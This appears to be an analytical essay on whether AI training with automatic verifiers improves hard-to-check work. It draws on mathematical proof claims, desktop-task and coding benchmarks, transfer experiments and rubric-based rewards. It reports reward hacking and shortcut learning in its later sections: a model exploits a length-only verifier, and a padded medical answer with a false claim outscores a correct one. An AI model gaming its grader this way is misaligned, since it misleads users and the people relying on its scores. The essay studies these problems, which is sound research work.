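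Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, and some to contain errors that may be serious. His view is reasonable given the first few weeks. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it reflects only the errors readers had found so far, and many of the papers are more than 100 pages long.

Even a Lean proof depends on an accurate translation of the problem into Lean. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in the October release matched the original problems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes solution did not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a real solution,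 but a different one from the paper's. OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs.

OpenAI announced still bigger results on 26 October, including a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-held assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems. It published the model's output for the disproof, but it has not published a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundation of particle physics, is mathematically sound. Five physicists are reviewing that proof and want to be convinced of it before they release it. Until then, it is an unconfirmed claim and can't be counted as a measured gain.

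Even a correct proof can be hard to use. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the October texts "AI slop", but Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he looked at cited other authors better than earlier AI papers had. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, twenty-eight winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, had warned that using open problems to test models could close off lines of inquiry without adding to understanding. A computer can check that a proof is valid, but no existing program checks whether it is illuminating. So the unevenness that Wei predicts between subjects also appears within a single manuscript. In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) had similarly distinguished competition problems with short answers from full research proofs, whose correctness is hard to establish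 without expert review.

### Office work on a simulated desktop

AI systems have improved less evenly at routine computer work. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, June 2026) is a benchmark of 108 tasks that an AI system carries out on a desktop computer, using ordinary programs and copies of 31 web services. One task is to file an expense claim. The system must follow a tutorial, find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through email and bank records, recover missing employee details from an old report, and react to an email that arrives halfway through and changes the task. It must also notice an inconsistency that only the user can resolve, and ask about it. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes in the first version.

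The scoring program checks the final state of the computer and awards credit for each checkpoint met, with an average of 27 checkpoints per task. A language model judges what a program can't, such as whether an email suits its context, and these judgments account for 11.5% of the total score. Under the stricter measure, a task counts only if the system earns full credit.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 completes 83.5% of the tasks in a cleaned-up version of the first benchmark. On OSWorld 2.0 it fully completed 20.6% of the tasks, the best result in the study, and earned 54.8% of the available credit. GPT-5.5 levelled off at around 13% full completion, though it used less than a fifth as many tokens. Stronger models have come out since.

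Requiring every checkpoint is a strict standard. A system that got each of 27 checkpoints right 94% of the time, independently, would fully complete only about a fifth of the tasks. But Claude missed much more than an occasional checkpoint. On the tasks it did not complete, it earned about 43% of the credit on average. *OSWorld 2.0* attributes the failures mainly to losing track of the task as a whole. The systems forgot constraints, missed information that arrived along the way, guessed when they should have asked the user, and spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes. They had little trouble with clicking, typing or writing code.

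These results don't fully fit Wei's rule, because a program can check nearly nine tenths of the score but the scores are low. The most likely explanation is that checking the result is only part of what makes a task easy to practice. Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls per task, so a single attempt takes a lot of time and compute. The tasks also take a lot of work to build. Trained annotators made about 90% of them largely by hand, after language models generated tasks with unrealistic files, disconnected steps and scoring rules that a system could exploit. Wei may still be right that AI will eventually solve such tasks, but the tests give little indication of when.

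The scores also depend on the tools a system can use. Most of the official results come from systems that can only click and type on the screen. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which has since been tested on *OSWorld 2.0*'s tasks, can also run commands directly. It uses the same language model to do the work, simulate the user who answers questions, and act as judge. Its score would not be comparable with Claude's, because it has more tools and because a small part of its score comes from a judge that might miss the same mistakes it does.

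### Code that passes its tests and code that maintainers accept

Programming allows a closer comparison, since automated tests and people can both judge the same piece of work. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, made this comparison in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from open-source software projects, in which a fix counts as correct if it passes the project's tests. Four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed fixes for 95 of the bugs as if a contributor had submitted them. The fixes came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, and the maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written them.

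The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had previously accepted, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore counted a 68% acceptance rate as a perfect score, so a model whose fixes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. Even with this adjustment, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests.

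Some rejected fixes did not solve the problem or broke something else. The tests missed these errors, but better tests could have caught them. Other fixes worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which is closer to the kind of quality that no program can judge.

METR cautions that the models had one try, while a human contributor would normally revise a fix after a reviewer's comments, and that better instructions might remove many of the complaints about style. The size of the gap is also not good evidence that AI improves more slowly on judged work. METR counted any fix that failed the tests as one the maintainers would reject, so before the adjustment the maintainers' score could never exceed the tests' score, though in a small check of 27 bugs, the maintainers would have accepted a fix that failed the tests in only one case.

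Growth in the gap would be better evidence of uneven gains. The maintainers' score rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error (a measure of how much a figure might vary by chance) of 5.5. When METR counted only models that were the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is indistinguishable from zero. On one of the three projects, the maintainers' score rose faster than the test score. The study is good evidence that passing tests overstates usefulness, but only weak evidence that the gap is growing.

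The reasons for rejection suggest that some judged qualities improve. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the main change was that fixes that had once failed the tests now failed only on style. From Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, it was mainly style that improved. The newest of these models is more than a year old, and the study can't show whether the trend continued.

### More code, few more releases

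The gap looks larger still when the measure is finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined the public activity of more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, with records of their AI tool use. They matched programmers who had started using a tool with similar programmers who hadn't, and compared how the two groups changed. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits, or saved changes, by 40%. Adding tools that a programmer directs in conversation brought the cumulative gain to 140%, and adding tools that work on their own brought it to 180%.

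The gains were smaller at later stages of production. MIT Sloan reports increases of 50% in new projects and 30% in releases, the versions programmers make available for use. Quartz (2026), describing the same research, reports 741% more lines of code and 20% more releases. It is unclear why the release figures differ. Demirer and colleagues also found moderately more new apps in four large app stores, but no increase in total use.

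They explain this with the weak-link hypothesis, in which the slowest step in a process limits the whole. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI effort and human effort, where the elasticity measures how easily one can stand in for the other and values well below 1 mean that it can do so only poorly. A simple version of the calculation shows the consequence. Suppose output Y depends equally on AI effort A and human effort H:

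Y = (½ A⁻³ + ½ H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. When A and H are both 1, output is 1. If AI effort rises by 180% to 2.8 while human effort stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even with unlimited AI effort, it would rise by no more than 26%. The researchers did not estimate the equal weights, which are only an illustration, but output has a ceiling with any weights as long as the elasticity is below 1.

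The study supports Wei's claim only indirectly, because it measures how much AI raises economic output more directly than how good AI is at judged work. Some of the human steps that hold back a release are hard to check, such as deciding what to build and whether it is good enough, but others are slowed by unrelated things such as meetings, legal approval and users' limited attention. A programmer may also adopt an AI tool because a busy period is about to begin, and matching can't fully rule that out.

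### What becomes a benchmark

*OSWorld 2.0* shows how benchmarks come to leave out work that is hard to check, the selection problem that weakens Wei's evidence from popular benchmarks. It aimed to include realistic, messy work. But when a task had too many acceptable answers for either a flexible program or a tightly limited AI judge to recognize, *OSWorld 2.0* narrowed the instructions or dropped the task. It also used an AI judge only if the judge was consistently accurate on examples with known answers. These decisions make the scores more trustworthy, but together they remove much of the open-ended work.

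Human judges avoid the problem but take far more work. METR needed maintainers to review 296 AI-written fixes to compare five models on one kind of task, and its reviewers disagreed with the projects' own past decisions about a third of the time. Judges of essays or business strategies are likely to disagree at least as much, which could easily hide a small improvement from one model to the next. Flat scores on open-ended work may therefore mean that the skill has stalled, or that the measurement is too coarse to show a change.

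Selective reporting can also make progress look better than it is in the areas where AI is improving fastest. OpenAI published its results on 372 problems but not the list of the several thousand on which its model failed, and Sutherland has argued that open science requires that list too. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether the failures share some feature, such as needing a new concept rather than a long calculation.

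### One general ability

Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, so a model that does better than its rivals on mathematics usually does better on coding and general knowledge too. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index relies on this pattern to place models on a single scale, much as psychologists use a general factor to describe the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. If one general ability explains most of the variation in scores, there might be little left for verifiability to explain.

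Suppose a model's ability is a single number C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D. A standard formula for the model's score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(D − C))

The score is 50% when ability equals difficulty, and it approaches 100% as ability rises. The table shows one improving model's scores on an easy benchmark and a hard one.

| Ability C | Score on easy benchmark (D = 0) | Score on hard benchmark (D = 3) |
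|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 1.5 | 82% | 18% |
| 3 | 95% | 50% |
| 4.5 | 99% | 82% |

The easy and hard scores rise at different rates entirely because of the difference in difficulty. As ability goes from 0 to 1.5, the easy score gains 32 points and the hard score 13, which could look as if the model is learning the easy kind of work much faster. As ability goes from 3 to 4.5, the easy score gains 4 points and the hard score 32. The gap between Claude Opus 4.8's scores on the two versions of OSWorld could arise in this way, and so could some of the difference between the trends in METR's study.

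The single-ability account does not explain why some benchmarks are harder than others. A task may have a high D because it needs long concentration or because developers have no cheap way to train models on it. In the second case, one number per model would still fit the scores well, even though some kinds of work would lag behind because they are hard to verify.

The account predicts that training should move every score in step, but DeepSeek's results for the stages of R1 do not fit this. On the scale of C, the verifier-only stage moved the model 0.68 on the AIME and 0.23 on AlpacaEval, which tests open-ended answers. The final stage, which added reward models, moved it 0.10 on the AIME and 1.46 on AlpacaEval. The shape of the curve can't explain the difference in the verifier-only stage, because that stage started from scores of 59% and 50%, where a point represents about the same change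 in C on both tests. Part of the final jump on AlpacaEval may reflect a more pleasing style, because a language model judges the test. Still, the results suggest that the type of reward affects which skills improve.

METR's reviews provide a second exception. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the 95 bugs, Claude 4 Opus on 60 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet on 63, yet the maintainers judged the quality of GPT-5's code to be substantially worse. Models with nearly equal test results can therefore differ in code quality as judged by people, which is evidence for more than one ability. But the difference might come from how much effort each company put into style, so it is not evidence that verifiability separates those abilities.

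Scores also tend to rise together partly because newer models have had more computation, more data and better methods. Almost any two skills that improved between 2021 and 2026 would therefore appear to be related. A general index measures only the skills its benchmarks test. If nearly all of those benchmarks are scored automatically, the index could keep rising while the quality of advice or fiction did not improve.

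## How far the gains spread to tasks that were not trained

Transfer is improvement on kinds of task that a model did not train on. If training on mathematics transferred to every other task, a developer could get better essays and advice by training on problems with answer keys, and it would hardly matter which tasks a program can check. Comparing a model trained with verifiers to one trained on human preferences is a poor way to measure transfer, because the two usually differ in both the questions they practiced and the source of the reward.

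### Separating the questions from the reward

Yin and colleagues varied the training tasks and the source of the reward separately. They trained copies of one pretrained 4-billion-weight model on 5,000 requests each, using the same algorithm and number of steps. Some copies trained on competition mathematics, some on questions from many subjects (mostly science and engineering), and some on ordinary chat requests with no reference answer. The reward came either from a verifier or from a reward model that scored the whole answer without a reference. The last column of the table gives how often a judging model chose the copy's answers to open-ended requests over a rival's.

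| Requests | Reward | MATH500 | AIME 2024–2026 | HumanEval (short programs) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | None | 71.6% | 7.7% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8% | 14.3% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8% | 12.5% | 81.1% | 34.3% |
| Many subjects | Verifier | 77.6% | 12.1% | 84.2% | 35.1% |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6% | 11.4% | 78.0% | 47.8% |
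| Chat | Reward model | 79.2% | 11.7% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

The mathematics and programming scores are hard to reconcile with Wei's explanation of why those skills improved first. A model that practiced only on chat, with no answer key, gained almost as much on MATH500 as one that practiced on mathematics with a verifier, so the answer key did not explain the gains at this scale. Practice on mathematics problems also raised the HumanEval score by 24 points, though the problems included almost no programming.

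Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may have learned something about correctness from human preferences. Alternatively, the model being trained may already have had most of the skill from pretraining, and almost any sensible reward brings it out. Training on only 1,000 chat requests produced nearly two thirds of the full gain on MATH500, raising the score to 76.4%.

The conversation scores support the claim that verifiers matter. With a verifier, the win rate reached only 30 to 35%, regardless of the training questions. An earlier model of the same size, trained with a verifier on 46 times as many questions, scored 30.3%. From the untrained model's 4.3%, training on mathematics with a verifier raised the win rate 45% as much as training on chat with a reward model did. A developer who trained only on answer keys would therefore get the full gain in mathematics and code but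 less than half of the available gain in conversation.

The pattern held in a model with 8 billion weights. It also held with a second judge, which gave much lower win rates of 8.9% for the mathematics model and 21.9% for the chat model. On the AIME, mathematics training had a small advantage in the table, but in the larger model it scored 13.5% and chat training scored 15.7%.

The main advantage of a verifier may be that a model can train against it for far longer than against a reward model before it starts reward hacking. A three-hour run is too short to test this.

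Later training can also undo earlier gains. When Yin and colleagues trained the chat model further on mathematics with a verifier, its win rate fell from 61.2% to 52.2%, while its MATH500 score rose by about one point.

### The same training in two model families

Cheng and colleagues found more widespread forgetting, which is the loss of skills during training on something else. They trained two models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems with GRPO and tested them on 18 benchmarks. One was a pretrained 14-billion-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family. The other was a 12-billion-weight model from Google's Gemma family that had already been trained to follow instructions. The table shows some of the scores before and after training.

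| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Science questions | 42.2 | 46.4 | 36.7 | 32.5 |
| Using software tools | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |
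| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
| Refusing the right requests (WildGuardTest) | 74.0 | 66.3 | 77.1 | 75.9 |

Outside mathematics, Qwen improved on 8 of 14 benchmarks and Gemma on 4. On 8 of the 14, one model improved while the other got worse, so the training subject alone does not determine where gains appear. Both models got worse at judging which requests to refuse, though Gemma's loss was small. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training raised its coding scores and raised its AIME 2024 score from 33.1% to 46.2%, but its scores on tool use and following exact instructions fell further.

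Some of the largest changes may have little to do with reasoning. CoQA scores an answer by comparing its words with a reference answer's, so a pretrained model that rambles will score badly even if it understood the passage. Qwen's jump from 11.8 to 53.6 could come largely from learning to answer the question and stop.

Cheng and colleagues also trained both models by imitation, on 40,000 worked solutions from a larger Qwen model. Qwen scored 63.0% on the 2024 AIME after imitation, compared with 33.1% after reinforcement learning. But its programming score fell from 29.4 to 18.8 and its science score fell to zero, while Gemma's scores fell on all 14 benchmarks outside mathematics. The zero probably means that the scoring program couldn't read Qwen's answers, not that the model had lost all its science knowledge. The overall pattern matches *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*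 (2025), which found that models trained with reinforcement learning transferred better than models trained by imitation, whatever their size, design or training data.

### Training as a change in the choice of strategy

Cheng and colleagues explain these mixed results with the strategy model that they also used for the flattening of gains. In it, a system first picks a strategy and then carries it out. The probability of using strategy z and giving answer y to question x is

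P(z, y | x) = P(z | x) × P(y | x, z)

In their account, training mainly changes the first factor. They then prove how the change carries over to a new question x′:

P_after(z | x′) ∝ P_before(z | x′) × Πᵢ [P_after(z | xᵢ) / P_before(z | xᵢ)]^cᵢ

The xᵢ are the training questions, and cᵢ measures how much the new question overlaps with training question i in the model's internal representation. So a strategy that became more common in training also becomes more common on new questions, to the extent that the model represents them as similar to the training questions. The formula does not depend on whether the strategy works on the new question.

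Suppose a model has only two strategies, using a formula and trying every case. The training question is how many whole numbers up to a million are divisible by 3 or 5. Trying every case would take far too long, so only the formula succeeds. The model uses the formula 30% of the time before training and 90% afterwards. The odds of choosing the formula therefore rise from 3:7 to 9:1, a 21-fold increase.

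Before training, the model was equally likely to use either strategy on a new question. If the overlap is 1, the odds of using the formula rise from 1:1 to 21:1, and the model uses it 95% of the time. If the overlap is 0.5, the odds rise by a factor of the square root of 21, to about 4.6:1, and the model uses the formula 82% of the time. If the overlap is 0, the odds stay at 1:1. If the new question asks for the smallest number with some irregular property, for which no formula exists, full overlap lowers the model's chance of success from 50% to 5%, even though it has learned nothing false about such questions.

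The theory also explains why imitation causes more forgetting. If both strategies had worked on the training question, the verifier would have rewarded both, and reinforcement learning would have kept them in their original proportions. Demonstrations that all used the formula would have taught the model to drop the other strategy even though it also worked. Gemma's broad losses after imitating a Qwen model fit this account, because a teacher from another family is more likely to use different strategies from the student's.

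The theorem makes three strong assumptions: the model chooses from a fixed list of strategies, its internal representation of each question stays frozen, and the training questions do not overlap with one another. Cheng and colleagues show that their measurements are compatible with the theory, but they did not measure the overlaps and use them to predict the results in the table. Because the theorem assumes a fixed list of strategies, it can't show that training never creates a new one.

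### Which training subjects spread furthest

Mathematics is the usual training subject because its answers are easy to check, but it was among the least transferable of six subjects tested in *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026). Yang, Liu and colleagues trained small models on one subject at a time and measured the effect on the others. Practice on questions about tables raised accuracy on simulation tasks by 14.6 percentage points, compared with 5.0 for the same amount of mathematics practice. Training on a random mix of all six subjects gave better results on every subject than training on any single one.

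They then built a schedule that chooses what to practice next. It favors a subject if the model is currently getting some attempts right and some wrong, and if the weight changes from practicing it point in the same direction as those from the other subjects. The second criterion has a simple justification. If gₖ is the gradient, or direction of steepest change in the training loss, for subject k, then a small training step of size η on subject k changes the loss on subject j by about

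−η (gₖ · gⱼ)

The dot product is positive when the two directions agree, so practice on k also reduces the loss on j. The schedule gave less time to mathematics and beat the alternatives by a modest 1.6 to 2.8 points, averaged over 14 benchmarks. All six subjects have checkable answers, so the result is not evidence about essays or advice.

Transfer among puzzles can be much larger. Stojanovski and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion weights on algorithmic puzzles, and its accuracy rose from 23.8% to 52.9% on algebra and from 0.8% to 23.2% on geometry. Training on algebra or games slightly lowered its accuracy on visual pattern puzzles. Results on standard tests depended on the starting model. Training on generated mathematics puzzles raised a Qwen model's score on the MATH benchmark from 48.5% to 58.2%, but a Llama model of the same size improved only from 45.1% to 46.2%.

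Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, trained a pretrained Qwen model with 7 billion weights on mathematics problems. Its average score on logic puzzles rose from 9.1% to 24.1%. On two sets of short programming tasks, its score rose from 70.1% to 82.0% on HumanEval but fell from 64.8% to 39.2% on MBPP. The model's ability to write short programs is unlikely to have both risen and fallen. The MBPP prompts included worked examples and the HumanEval prompts did not, so the model may simply have become worse at following the examples' layout. Li and colleagues instead conclude that mathematical practice hinders coding.

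Li and colleagues' puzzle results support the same conclusion. The pretrained model scored 0.3% on the Zebra logic-grid puzzles and 31.2% after training on code. A version that had already learned to follow instructions scored 31.5% without any of this training. Training on code probably taught the model to present its answers in a form the scoring program could find. Li and colleagues also report that a mismatch between training and test prompts severely lowers scores. Tests on small pretrained models therefore overstate both transfer and forgetting.

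### Right answers without the right method

A model can also score well on new questions without having learned the skill they are supposed to test. Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, trained a model with 7 billion weights to find the longest increasing subsequence of a list of numbers. In the list 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, for example, that subsequence is 335, 452, 606, which has length 3. The verifier checked only the length of the subsequence, and the test lists differed in length from the training lists.

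The model soon stopped writing out its reasoning and gave only answers. Its most common answer over 256 attempts was right for about 58% of the lists, but the model identified the correct numbers for only about 8%. When Alam and Rastogi rewarded the sequence itself instead, that figure rose to about 40%, so training with a stricter verifier taught the model much more of the intended skill.

To look for shortcuts, they tried to predict the trained model's answers from features of the list, such as its length and how often the numbers rise. The features explained 74% of the variation in its answers and none of the variation in the untrained model's. The missing sequences are better evidence of a shortcut, because some of the features come from standard methods for solving the problem and would also predict the answers of a model that solved it properly.

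Their other task was to choose as many non-overlapping activities as possible from a timetable. On this task, rewarding only the answer did improve the model's method. The schedule the model gave most often was exactly right 34% of the time, up from 0.4%. The usual method starts by sorting the activities by finishing time, so Alam and Rastogi also tried rewarding correct sorting. The model then gave the sorted list as its final answer, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero.

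A good method can also fail to carry over. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) gave a model a function's code and an output, and asked for several inputs that would produce that output. For example, a sorting function turns both 312 and 231 into 123. After training, the model solved about 90% of the problems of the trained kind, including ones with functions it had not seen. It worked backwards from the output in 85% of its attempts and guessed whole strings one after another in the rest.

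On three harder sets of problems, the share of attempts that worked backwards fell below 50%, and many attempts ran out of space while guessing. Accuracy fell to 6% on functions that change the length of the string. The model could work backwards but often did not on the problems that most needed it. Under Cheng and colleagues' theory, the harder problems may have overlapped too little with the training problems for the new preference to carry over.

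Pang and Wang largely fixed this by mixing in problems that have exactly one solution. These resemble the hard tests less than the original training problems do, but they reward working backwards more consistently. The share of attempts on the harder sets that used the better strategy nearly doubled. The mix of checkable tasks used in training can therefore matter more than how closely those tasks resemble the final test.

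### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether training with verifiers ever gives a model an ability that it lacked. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that it does not. Instead of giving each model one attempt per problem, they gave it up to 1,024 and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. If p is the chance of success in one attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

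pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With one attempt per problem, models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the base models they started from, but the base models caught up and passed them as the number of attempts grew. This held across mathematics, coding and questions about images. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that current training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and often narrows the range of problems it can solve. Distillation, in which a model imitates a stronger one, did add new ways of reasoning.

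Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern, so researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. Of the 25 very hard school-type problems that the untrained model solved, 24 had at least one attempt with sound reasoning. The researchers checked only a handful of problems from the much harder AIME.

According to Cheng and colleagues, Liu and colleagues reported in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged training widens the range of problems a model can solve, mostly where the untrained model rarely succeeds. Cheng and colleagues reproduced both results in tests with 1,024 attempts at each problem. The models had practiced only on mathematics, not on BoxNet, which is a puzzle from Stojanovski and colleagues' collection.

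| Test and model | One attempt, before | One attempt, after | 1,024 attempts, before | 1,024 attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, Qwen | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025, Qwen | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025, Gemma | 18.1% | 20.5% | 66.7% | 60.0% |
| BoxNet, Qwen | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% |
| BoxNet, Gemma | 9.1% | 7.3% | 16.0% | 30.0% |

The AIME figures are weak evidence. Each year has 30 problems, so the drop from 90.0% to 83.3% is a difference of two problems. Also, 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer to a problem about 64% of the time. The BoxNet gains are larger and provide stronger evidence.

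Training can lower or raise the share of problems a model solves in many attempts just by changing how often the model uses strategies it already has. Suppose that before training, a model has a 1% chance of solving each of two problems, and training raises one chance to 80% and lowers the other to zero. The average score on a single attempt rises from 1% to 40%, but the share of problems solved in 1,024 attempts falls from nearly 100% to 50%. If training instead raises a 0.01% chance to 1%, the chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts rises from about 10% to nearly 100%. The model would then appear to have gained an ability that it already had to a very small degree.

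Other experiments also suggest that short training mostly draws out abilities the model already has. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-type word problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Before training, the model could already solve all 29 within 64 attempts. With longer training, the model's reasoning also improved modestly, but better formatting accounted for much more of the gain.

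*Select and Improve* (2026) controlled which strategies models could choose from. It first taught them by imitation to reason forwards, backwards or both ways, and then applied reinforcement learning. Models taught only one strategy levelled off at about 50 to 60% on longer problems. The model taught both did better because it could learn which one suited each kind of problem.

The dispute depends partly on what counts as a new ability. A language model gives some tiny probability to almost any text, so with unlimited attempts every model would solve almost any problem. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on numbers of attempts that are practical today. But an ability that appears in only one attempt out of a thousand is useful only if something can pick out the right attempt. A computer can do that for a program with tests but not for legal advice, where a user needs the first answer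 to be good.

Gains in reliability also compound over long tasks. If a task has 20 steps and a model completes each with a probability of 80%, it finishes the whole task about 1% of the time. At 98% per step, it finishes 67% of the time. Training could therefore turn a task the model almost never finishes into one it usually finishes, without teaching it a new way to do any step.

### What small models can show about large ones

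Experiments on small open models can vary one factor at a time, so they can show that the type of reward or the choice of subject causes a difference. But their estimates of the size of that difference are less likely to apply to frontier models, the most capable ones. Cheng and colleagues' models were about a fiftieth of the size of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and trained for about a fiftieth as many steps. Small pretrained models also start with obvious faults, such as rambling or badly laid-out answers, which almost any training repairs. And most of these tests ask for a single answer, whereas frontier models increasingly work through long tasks with tools.

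The best evidence from a large model is consistent with what Yin and colleagues found about conversation. R1-Zero scored 24.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, below the 29.9% that their 4-billion-weight model reached after three hours of training on mathematics. The two studies may have used different judges, and R1-Zero's mixing of languages probably lowered its score. Even so, much more training on checkable problems did not by itself produce good conversation.

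Other laboratory results are less informative. Meta reported gains for Muse Spark in training scores, which are not evidence of transfer. Commercial models usually train on many subjects with several kinds of reward at once, so their scores can't show which part of the training improved which skill. A clear answer would require training two copies of a frontier model on the same budget, one with verifiers alone and one with reward models. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took thousands of times as much compute as each of Yin and colleagues' runs, which took 20 to 27 GPU-hours.

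## Turning open-ended work into something that can be scored

Training a model on problems with answer keys does not reliably improve its advice or conversation, so researchers have tried to find ways to score open-ended work too. Open-ended tasks have no reference answer, and the quality of a response is a matter of judgment. Some methods score responses against a list of criteria or use a model to look for faults. Others score the parts of a task that a program can check, or wait for real-world outcomes.

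### Rubrics and model graders

A rubric is a written list of criteria for judging an answer. An expert can write it, or a language model can draft it from an expert's answer. During training another language model, the grader, reads each attempt and decides which criteria it meets. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define the reward as

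R = [ Σ₊ wₖ gₖ + Σ₋ |wₖ| (1 − gₖ) ] / Σ |wₖ|

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the grader finds that the criterion holds and 0 otherwise. Σ₊ covers features a good answer should have. Σ₋ covers faults, which carry negative weights, so an attempt earns credit for avoiding them. The reward lies between 0 and 1, and GRPO uses it as it uses a verifier's verdict. An answer key amounts to a rubric with a single criterion, as Gunjal, Wang and colleagues observed in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025).

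An expert writes a rubric once per question, however many attempts the model makes. If writing one takes half an hour, 20,000 rubrics take 10,000 hours, far less than marking every attempt by hand. The grader also needs computing time.

Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, tested the method on a pretrained Qwen model with 7 billion weights. One experiment used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. They trained on about 3,500 of its questions and held back 1,000 for testing. They compared several sources of reward, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader.

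| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Grader gives a mark from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Grader compares the attempt with a reference answer, then gives a mark | 31.7% |
| Rubric drafted by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric drafted by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer or a rubric alone raised the score by about 8 points, and the two together raised it by 12. Rubrics written by physicians did no better than rubrics a model drafted from a good answer, and using the model's rubrics makes the method much cheaper. A fixed list of general criteria, such as conciseness, worked less well than criteria written for each question. In the rubric rows above, the grader read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark. Gunjal and colleagues found this somewhat better than adding up weights, although adding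 up weights is easier to inspect. It is also harder to tune.

GPT-4o-mini did the grading in both training and testing, so a model that had learned to exploit the grader's mistakes would have scored well in both. The smaller gains on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, do not have this weakness.

### One medical answer, ten criteria

Suppose someone writes that their 70-year-old father has had a swollen, painful calf since a long flight two days ago, and asks what he should do. In the invented rubric below, 90 of the 100 points are for things the answer should include.

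| Criterion | Points | Short answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a blood clot in the leg as a possible cause | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Advises seeing a doctor the same day | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Gives the signs of a clot in the lung and advises calling an ambulance for them | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Names the usual test, an ultrasound scan | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Explains the link with the flight | 5 | 0 | 5 |
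| Mentions other possible causes | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Mentions other risk factors | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Describes the treatment | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Points out that it can't replace an examination | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Makes no false medical claim | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **65** | **90** |

The short answer is two sentences long: the father may have a clot and should see a doctor today, and he should call an ambulance if he becomes breathless or has chest pain. The padded answer runs to a page. It contains the same advice and everything else on the list, but also the false statement that a clot is unlikely if he can still walk normally. He might stay at home because of it.

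The padded answer scores 25 points higher than the short one, even though the grader made no mistake. The short answer would score higher only if the penalty for the false claim were more than 35 points. If the grader misses the false claim, the padded answer gets full marks.

Real rubrics have a similar imbalance. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward the presence of something, while 8.6% went to criteria that reward the absence of errors or other undesirable content. They point out that it is much easier to list the facts an answer should contain than every way it could mislead or ramble.

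### Training against a rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues, also at Scale AI, tested the effect of training with such rubrics on a 7-billion-weight Qwen model that already followed instructions. They trained it on about 12,500 medical questions in some runs and 19,800 science questions in others, with either a weak or a strong grader. On medical criteria, the weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the majority of a reference panel of three frontier models 83% of the time, and the strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, did so 92% of the time.

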